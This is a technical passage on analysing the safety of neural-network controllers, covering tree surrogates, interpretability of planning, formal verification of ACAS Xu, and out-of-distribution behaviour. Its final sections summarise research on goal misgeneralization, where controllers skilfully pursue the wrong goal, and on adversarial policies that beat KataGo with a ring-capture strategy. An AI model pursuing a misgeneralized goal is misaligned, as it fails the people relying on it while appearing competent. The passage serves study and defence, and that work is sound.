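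Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how the choice of inputs affects a decision tree's fidelity to the network it approximates. They fitted trees to networks that steer five simulated drones, which exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. Fidelity was 78.2% with the drones' raw observations as inputs. It rose to 89.4% when they added spatial features such as the distance to the nearest neighbor, to 94.7% with message features, and to 97.9% with task features. Each tree had about 1,800 questions.

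The fidelity an engineer needs depends on what the tree is for. Bastani and colleagues meant the tree to replace the network. Fidelity then no longer matters for safety, because the tree is the controller and an analyst can read its control algorithm directly. Engineers can also write a constraint into the tree. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues checked the tree and found a starting position from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree, with a safer command for this case, and proved that the corrected tree never loses.

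*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also treats the tree as the controller. When a check finds states from which the tree will violate a safety limit, the method trains it further from those states. In a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, this produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 of 60 when the extra training started from ordinary states. In the pole-balancing task, no tree was proved safe for the full 200 steps, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

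They also checked three VIPER trees, which they had selected for nearly perfect scores in balancing the pole. All three passed the 10-step check that Bastani and colleagues had used in 2018, but none passed a 200-step check. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so the chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 test runs is about 0.012%.

Most analysts, though, have to assess a network that will stay in control, and for them the tree is only an explanation of that network. In the Pong example, the simplified tree and the network both scored perfectly in 50 runs, but the check found a failure in the tree that did not occur in the network. An analyst who treated the tree as the network's control algorithm would have recorded a loss scenario that does not exist.

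### When 99% fidelity is not enough

A more dangerous error is for the tree to be safe where the network is not. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 states, of which 50, or 0.5%, lie near the boundary of the unsafe region. A tree with 99% fidelity disagrees with the network in 100 states, and these may include all 50 near the boundary. A second tree might have lower fidelity overall but be much more accurate near the boundary:

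| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in the 50 states near the boundary | 50 | 1 |
| Disagreements in the other 9,950 states | 50 | 299 |
| Overall fidelity | 99% | 97% |
| Fidelity near the boundary | 0% | 98% |

Tree A has the higher overall fidelity, but it fails to match the network in every state where a small change in the command is most likely to determine whether a hazard follows. An engineer who looked only at overall fidelity would choose tree A, but measuring fidelity near the boundary would reverse that choice.

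But fifty states are too few for a reliable measurement. With one disagreement in 50, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 9.1%. The engineers can get more data by creating states near the boundary. For the car on a dry road, they could choose random speeds, set each gap within 2 m of the limit, 0.5v + v²/16, and compare the two commands without simulating a whole drive. If they test 299 such states and the tree and the network agree in all of them, the upper bound for states chosen this way is 1%.

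Fidelity also counts all disagreements equally. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the car must brake. If the network coasts there but the tree brakes, an analysis of the tree will miss a real UCA. If the network brakes but the tree coasts, the analysis will report a UCA that the network doesn't have. If both brake hard enough but at different levels, the disagreement doesn't matter for this hazard. A more useful measure is how often the two agree on whether the command belongs to the set of hazardous pairs, H, with missed and falsely reported UCAs counted separately.

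Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that how often a policy agrees with the best one can be a poor guide to how well it performs. In a corridor, a side exit near the left end gives a large reward, and the right end gives a slightly smaller one. The best policy goes left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with it in every state but one, yet misses the exit and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere.

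Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between their drone trees and networks were in crowded states, with at least three neighbors in communication range, and only 7% were in states within two cells of another drone. They think this is why their safety results carried over from the trees to the networks better than their results on finding targets. But the 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how common close-range states are. The trees disagree with the networks in 2.1% of all states, so disagreements at close range make up about 0.15% of all states. If 10% of states are at close range, the trees and networks agree in about 98.5% of those states. If only 0.5% are, they agree in about 71%.

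They also derive a bound for the worst case. If a tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of states, and a run lasts H steps (here a number, not the set of hazardous pairs), then

probability of a collision with the network ≤ probability with the tree + H × ε.

Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound excludes nothing, as they acknowledge. To keep the bound below their limit of 1%, the trees could disagree with the networks in at most one of about 28,600 states.

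They therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2%. This is reassuring for the random starting positions they used, but it is ordinary test evidence that they could have collected without the trees. They note that drones starting close together or near the edge of the grid might behave less safely.

### Simplified models outside the training distribution

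Fidelity depends on the test set, so a surrogate that fits well in familiar situations may fit badly in new ones. For example, if no car in the training data drove faster than 30 m/s, a decision tree will have no splits above that speed and will give the same command at 31 m/s as at 50 m/s, though the network's output may keep changing.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network remain accurate on unfamiliar inputs. They used small language models instead of controllers, and simplified one part of each model's internals instead of fitting a tree. The advantage was that they could control exactly how the new inputs differed from the old ones.

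The models learned to complete sequences of brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be far back in the sequence. It does this with attention, a calculation that determines how much each earlier symbol influences the prediction. Friedman and colleagues trained the models on 200,000 sequences. In tests, the original models were almost perfect on both familiar and new arrangements of brackets, and about 75% accurate when brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

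They then simplified the attention calculation. One method compressed its inputs to a few dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of their variation on training sequences as possible. With only four dimensions, the simplified models made the same predictions as the originals on nearly all familiar arrangements, but deviated considerably on new ones, where the originals still worked almost perfectly. The compressed inputs retained rough features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer ones that the original models needed for unfamiliar sequences.

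Another method let only the symbol with the most attention influence the prediction. It also matched the original on new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. This kind of error would be dangerous in a hazard analysis, because the surrogate would succeed in some unfamiliar situations where the controller fails. The result also shows that a surrogate can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

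Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, which they trained to predict Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models were again less faithful to the originals in the unfamiliar languages, especially when the next characters repeated a word from earlier in the code. For such words, simplifying a single component reduced agreement with the original to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar inputs do not always make a simplified model less faithful.

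Although these percentages do not apply to a drone or a car, the same cause probably does, because any method that keeps what matters most in the training data can discard something that matters only outside it. Adding unfamiliar states to the fitting data should help, but only with the kinds that somebody thought to include.

### Tracing a plan inside a network

A surrogate can reproduce a network's commands without computing them in the same way. To learn how the network computes them, researchers look for parts of it that represent something meaningful, change those parts, and check whether the behavior changes as expected. Two groups did this in 2025 for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The game is therefore a simple model of commands from which a system cannot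 recover.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to read the network's plans. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, that used the network's internal values to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. A second kind of probe predicted the player's movements. Both were far more accurate than probes that received only the picture of the board. The predicted moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

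This alone does not show that the network uses the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered its internal values to represent a plan for the long route and counted a success if the network then solved the level that way. Changing the player's route worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. Changing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The results for random changes varied widely between trials.

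Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels, which are grids of internal values with one value per square, and found that many represent a direction of movement. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds a plan in roughly four stages:

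- It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends these routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- It puts negative values at obstacles, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
- If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they erased the memory of the 59 channels they had identified as holding the plan, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. They also changed channel values to make the network choose a different move, which worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with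 the player channels. The player channels only matter when the player is not pushing a box. When they cut the connections through which competing directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

The account is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the channels outside the plan lowers performance, so those channels contribute something. The interventions also sometimes fail. A UCA that occurs in one level in a thousand could easily depend on the unexplained part of the controller.

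Even so, this kind of reconstruction can help distinguish a wrong process model from an inadequate control algorithm, which a tree cannot do. In the Sokoban network, eight channels mainly represent the positions of the targets, boxes and player, and others represent the plan. If the network pushes a box into a corner, an analyst could check whether it represented the box in the wrong place or planned badly despite representing the positions correctly.

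Testers can also use the mechanism to decide what to test. The network extends routes only a few squares at a time, and it favors short routes because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. One possible loss scenario is therefore that the network commits to a push before the negative values from a distant obstacle have spread back to the box. This gives testers a reason to vary the distance between a box and a dead end, which they would not get from the rules of Sokoban alone.

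The same knowledge was also useful outside the training distribution. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. This is only one level, but it suggests that an explanation based on a network's actual connections can remain useful where a fitted approximation may fail.

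Few controllers would be this easy to trace. Sokoban has a small board and simple rules, and the network's internal grids line up with the board's squares. A network that drives a car from camera images has no such squares to line up with. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a second game, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

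### Adding layers and training to the control structure

DeepSTPA, the extension of STPA by Qi and colleagues, puts the inside of the network into the control structure itself, whereas all the studies in their survey had treated a learned component as a single box. Each layer gets its own box, and so does each stage of development, from preparing the simulator and the reward to training, evaluation and deployment. For the emergency braking system, they give five examples of UCAs:

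| DeepSTPA entry | Place in ordinary STPA |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer designs an incomplete reward function | A control action by a person, without a context |
| 2. The developer chooses wrong training settings | A control action by a person, without a context |
| 3. The braking component does not provide the correct signal | A UCA for the network, without a context |
| 4. A layer scans the image too coarsely and extracts too little information | A cause, for the fourth step |
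| 5. The network's estimate of the best achievable reward differs from the true value | A cause, for the fourth step |

The boxes for development improve the diagram because they let analysts trace an unsafe braking command back to a missing penalty in the reward, which a diagram of the car in operation cannot show. A developer who designs a reward is a controller in the STPA sense, because the reward influences what the network will do and test results come back as feedback.

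The boxes for layers add less, because entry 4 describes a design flaw and entry 5 an estimation error, and neither is a command that is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. An analyst can still use entry 4 to devise a test, such as one with small or distant obstacles that a coarse scan might miss, but a list of possible causes would be enough for that. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for AI controllers, arranged by the parts of an ordinary control loop.

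A layer may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In the Sokoban networks, every layer represented the plan, and the meaningful parts were channels and the connections between them. A diagram with one box per layer would have had three boxes with nearly the same content and would not have shown how the network plans. Researchers found the plan through experiments on the network, which a diagram cannot replace.

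Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially", but they also rate DeepSTPA as taking more time and effort. These are their own ratings, and most of the resulting safety requirements are general advice on training, such as using more varied data, and do not refer to a particular braking situation.

### Using a reconstruction in the analysis

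A tree is most useful for finding states to test. Suppose one path through the car's tree leads to coasting for gaps of 30 to 40 m and speeds of 15 to 25 m/s. Part of that range lies in the unsafe region, for example a gap of 32 m at 20 m/s. The analyst records coasting there as a suspected UCA and runs the network on states in that region. If the network also coasts, the UCA is real, and the path gives a first description of when it occurs. If the network brakes, the analyst can rule out the UCA only for the tested states.

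Farooq and Iqbal recommend following only the paths through the tree that lead to collision-prone commands, which reduces trees with thousands of nodes to parts with 8 to 15 nodes.

If the tree and the network disagree mostly in similar states, the network may be responding to something that is not among the tree's inputs. For a train door controller, disagreements that occur mostly at night would suggest adding lighting to the tests. If they occur mostly when the platform is on the left, the context table may be missing a variable. For the drones, the disagreements cluster in crowded states, which is a reason to run more tests with many neighbors.

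These methods do not let an analyst rule out a UCA. Even if no path through the tree leads to a hazardous command, the network may still give one in a state where the two disagree, or in a state outside both the training and test sets. An incomplete account of the mechanism has the same weakness, since the command may come from the unexplained part. Bastani and colleagues noted that the network in their simplified Pong game did not have the flaw they had found in the tree, but that they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

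## Proving that a region contains no unsafe command

Bastani and colleagues could prove that their corrected Pong tree never loses because a program can check a tree's rules one at a time. A neural network built from the most common kind of unit is also a list of rules, but the list is far too long to read. Verification tools can still prove that no input in a given region leads to an unsafe command, including inputs that fall between those tested.

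### A network as a list of rules

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. Each pattern therefore gives a rule that if the input satisfies certain inequalities, the command follows a certain linear formula.

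A network with 300 units has at most 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns, but most of them never occur for any input. For example, a first layer with 50 units and five inputs can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million regions, though later layers divide these further. Such a network is "not rule-like" in the sense that it has too many rules to read, and their conditions seldom match anything an analyst would name.

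*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a linear property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, a tool can often prove or disprove a property without checking most of the patterns of active and inactive units.

### An example with two units

Suppose a small network sets the braking level, u, for a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. Its only input is the gap to the obstacle, d, and it has two units:

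h₁ = max(0, d − 30), h₂ = max(0, 30 − d), u = 7 − 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂.

By the earlier formula for this car, braking at 5.43 m/s² for the next half-second is enough at a gap of 28 m, and gentler braking is enough at larger gaps. An analyst could therefore rule out the UCA for gaps between 28 and 32 m by proving that u never falls below 5.5. This condition is stricter than necessary, especially at 32 m, but Reluplex accepts only linear conditions and the true boundary is curved.

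Reluplex looks for a counterexample, here a gap in the range with u below 5.5. It can reason as follows:

1. For u to be below 5.5, h₁ + h₂ must be more than 3.
2. Neither unit can exceed 2, because d is never more than 2 m from 30. Both must therefore be more than 1.
3. If h₁ is more than 1, d is more than 31. But then h₂ is 0, which contradicts step 2.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds for every gap in the range.

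Bound propagation works forward from the inputs instead. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so u is at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5. This bound is too low to prove the property, because the calculation allows both units to reach 2 at once, which is impossible. A tool can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases at d = 30. If d is at least 30, then h₂ is 0 and u is at least 6, and the other case gives the same result. The tool can also avoid the split by tracking how each bound depends on d. Within the range, h₁ is at most (d − 28)/2 and h₂ is at most (32 − d)/2, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 2 and u is at least 6.

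For larger networks, Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input implies, then repairs these mismatches one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

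### Collision avoidance with 45 networks

The best-known test case for these tools is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which need less than 3 megabytes in total.

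Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. It has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

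| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
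| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a "weak left", if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But a counterexample is not always an unsafe control action. For example, 35 networks violated another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. This was judged acceptable after further examination because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory.

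The second property in the table corresponds to this UCA: "The collision-avoidance system advises 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying toward the aircraft." The proof applies only when the intruder is also within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, its heading is nearly opposite to the aircraft's, and the speeds are at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

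At these speeds, the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep them 500 feet apart, the usual limit for a near mid-air collision. Such a state is therefore outside K, the largest set of states that can be kept safe. The "strong right" property covers distances of 250 to 400 feet at the same altitude, where a near mid-air collision has already happened. Both proofs show that the networks give sensible advisories in an emergency, but not that they prevent emergencies.

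### Following the commands over time

To find out whether the system prevents collisions, an analyst has to combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this under favorable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, both speeds are constant, and the intruder flies straight. The system updates its advisory every second.

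Their method works backward from collisions:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells, by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the states in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
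4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the first case the cell is safe, and in the second there is a path to a collision.
5. Replay the path with the original network, without rounding. If there is no collision, use a finer grid.

Rounding limits the network to a finite number of different inputs, so the analyst can run it on every one. The method works for any size or type of network, as long as it has few input variables. A proof of safety applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, though engineers could build such a system. It would again behave like a large lookup table, but without storing the table.

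The search usually found a collision involving the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, an aircraft flies at 114 feet per second while an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If both continued straight ahead, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system orders a weak right turn, and it keeps the aircraft turning right until the two are 254 feet apart. The system causes this collision, but a proof about the network's response at a single moment would not reveal that, because no single weak turn causes it.

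In another encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and a near mid-air collision followed a few seconds later. Bak and Tran consider a jump in one of the network's inputs a likely cause. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement directly behind the aircraft can change the number from one end of the scale to the other. The advisory switched when this happened. The physical situation had hardly changed, so a context table would have put the moments before and after the switch in the same row.

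They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounding is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They also found a case where the original system leads to a collision at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, so the result gives a fairly precise operating limit.

Random simulation is much less effective than the backward search at finding collisions. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions. Even in 150 million encounters, every colliding intruder was flying at more than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

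The collisions are more convincing because they happen even under favorable assumptions, such as perfect sensors. But those assumptions also weaken the safety proof, since a real intruder may turn. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, two aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

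A different approach needs only a proof about a single step. Engineers train a second network, called a safety certificate, that marks a set of states as safe. They then prove that the set contains no failures and that, from any state in the set, the controller keeps the system in the set for the next step. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it (the set is forward-invariant) and stays safe as long as the model of its dynamics is accurate.

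### The size of the networks

The yearly competition for verification tools gives an idea of the scale on which researchers now work. The 2025 competition had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems, including these:

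| Problem | Network parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Taxiing aircraft, with a network that generates the camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The ACAS Xu problems now have a time limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, the 42 proofs about an approaching intruder took an average of 11 minutes.

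The number of parameters is only a rough measure of how hard a proof is, because the regions differ so much. For the safety certificates, a proof has to cover the entire state space, and the network includes both the controller and the equations of motion. For an image classifier, the region is typically a single photograph in which each pixel may change slightly. Even a proof for one photograph can be too hard. In a separate trial on six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, which combines linear bounds with splitting, did not solve 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. So even if a tool completed a proof for a network with 138 million parameters, it might not be able to verify a controller of that size in every situation that fits a row of a context table.

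Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose errors. The tool SobolBox reports that a property holds when its search of the network's outputs finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is not a sound proof. An analyst who receives the answer "holds" should check how the tool reached it.

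Rounding errors are another weakness, because many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, while a real computer rounds them. Reluplex also rounds numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct result. Rounding matters most when a command is very close to the limit, so engineers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter property.

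### What a proof covers

A proof applies to one network, a stated input region, a model of the process and a stated property. For example, the proof for the two-unit braking network covers gaps of 28 to 32 m at 20 m/s, but not a gap of 27 m or a speed of 21 m/s. It also does not cover braking when there is no obstacle, which may be a separate UCA.

The set of hazardous pairs, H, depends on the process model. On a wet road, H changes, so the theorem about the network remains true but no longer rules out the UCA. Retraining the network doesn't change H, but the engineers have to repeat the proof.

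Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that if a model has a property and the assumptions linking the model to the real system hold, the real system has the property too. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. The papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about the neural networks explicitly.

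### Controllers that use a camera

Even the input region is hard to state for a controller that works from camera images. An analyst can write "the aircraft is left of the centre line" as an inequality about its position, but not as a condition on pixels. Hsieh and colleagues similarly note that the requirement to stay in a lane is clear, but lanes are difficult to define by pixel brightness.

One solution is to train another network to generate the images. In the competition's taxiing problem, this network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for many verification tools. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

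Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, remove the camera and the perception network altogether and replace them with measured error probabilities. They use the same taxiing system and 11,108 images as in their work on weakest assumptions, here with five positions and three headings. For the heading, TaxiNet's estimates give these probabilities:

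| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for position, then combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. A program can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or exceed a heading of 35 degrees within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds.

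The published probabilities are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. There is a 26.6% chance that perception errors make the controller turn right. If it does, the aircraft is then right of the centre line and heading right, and the controller has a 3.7% chance of wrongly turning right again, which takes the heading past its limit. The probability of both errors is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

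This approach assumes that the controller will sometimes commit the UCA and estimates how often, rather than proving that a region contains no unsafe command. For a worst-case analysis, the 1% path is enough to confirm the UCA in the model. The probability is more useful for deciding whether the network needs improvement and which of its errors matter most.

The calculation also depends heavily on the images. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so this error has zero probability in the model. But by the earlier formula for failure-free tests, its true probability could be as high as 0.14%. The error is dangerous because it can make an aircraft already heading left turn further left. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but the program could not get past a horizon of four steps in two hours. To save computing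 time, they also left out errors that had never occurred. Including them made very little difference in the one case where they could compare.

More seriously, the model draws each perception error independently of the last. If low sun causes TaxiNet to misjudge the heading in one image, it will probably cause the same error in the next. The probability of two wrong turns in a row could then be much higher than 1%, even if every percentage in the table is correct.

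To calculate their probabilities, Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images represent the conditions in operation and that those conditions do not change over time. If most of the images come from dry, clear days, the 95.7% accuracy for left headings is weak evidence of accuracy on a wet taxiway at night.

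## When inputs differ from the training data

A wet taxiway at night is out of distribution for a network trained only on dry taxiways in daylight. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that many networks drift toward an average output on such inputs, which partly contradicts what it describes as the prevailing belief that they behave erratically. Other networks stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal, and some very strong ones lose to opponents that an amateur could beat. An analyst can anticipate some of this behavior, but a predictable command can still be hazardous.

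### Drifting toward an average output

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on less and less familiar inputs, such as noisy photographs, or sketches of objects that had appeared only in photographs. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs usually moved toward a single constant. It was close to the best output a network could give without any input at all:

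c* = arg min Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where the yᵢ are the correct outputs in the training data and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Kang and colleagues explain this by the strength of the signals inside the network. An unfamiliar input produces weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on constants that each layer adds regardless of the input.

The loss determines whether the average output is cautious. In one test, a system could name the object in an image or abstain. It gained 1 point for a correct name, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common objects, always giving the same name scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the best choice for a system that ignores the image. Networks that had learned to predict these points abstained more often as the images became less like the training data.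 Ordinary classifiers, which had learned only to name the object, never abstained.

In an unfamiliar scene, a braking network could easily drift toward an unsafe output. Suppose it learns to copy a human driver by minimizing squared error, and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² for 5% of the time and not at all otherwise. The constant output with the lowest loss is the average, 0.3 m/s². The network would drift toward that value in an unfamiliar scene, although a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap needs steady braking of about 6.7 m/s² to stop in time. Engineers could choose a loss that favors stronger braking, but no constant level is safe everywhere, since full braking is hazardous with a truck close behind.

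The drift has exceptions. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its estimates drifted toward the average if the faces were blurred but away from it if they were speckled with noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. Inputs designed to fool a network can also push its output away from the average. Kang and colleagues leave controllers that act over many steps to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about a drone or a car.

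*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions about training, the outputs of simple ReLU networks approach a straight line as an input moves further in one direction. The two-unit braking network from the previous section was not trained, but it shows why such extrapolation can be dangerous. It brakes at 6 m/s² or more for gaps of 28 to 32 m. At a gap of 10 m, the same formula gives 7 − 0.5 × 20 = −3, which would accelerate the car toward the obstacle.

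### Skilled behavior with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the controller still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

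The researchers then made the end wall permeable to find out what the controller was heading for. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. An analyst who inferred the controller's goal from those values would have predicted that it would stop there.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the controller to find coins anywhere. But engineers have to know which features to separate. Another controller was trained in a maze where the target was always a yellow line, so nothing in its training determined whether color or shape mattered. When it later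 had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

These are old results from small games, but newer robots make similar mistakes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the researchers changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, and made similar changes to other tasks, the success rate fell almost to zero. The robots tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one, so it had apparently learned what to do from the scene.

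A hazard analysis can easily miss this kind of failure because the controller looks competent. It would pass a test of whether it still avoids obstacles. Testers need to look for features that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level, and set up scenes in which they appear separately.

### Go programs and a worst-case opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo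 examined ten million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of the time. Yet amateurs could beat this opponent, and human experts could learn its strategy and use it themselves.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new opponents using similar rings still won 65% of games against one updated version and 56% against a later one. The extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but it did not remove the weakness.

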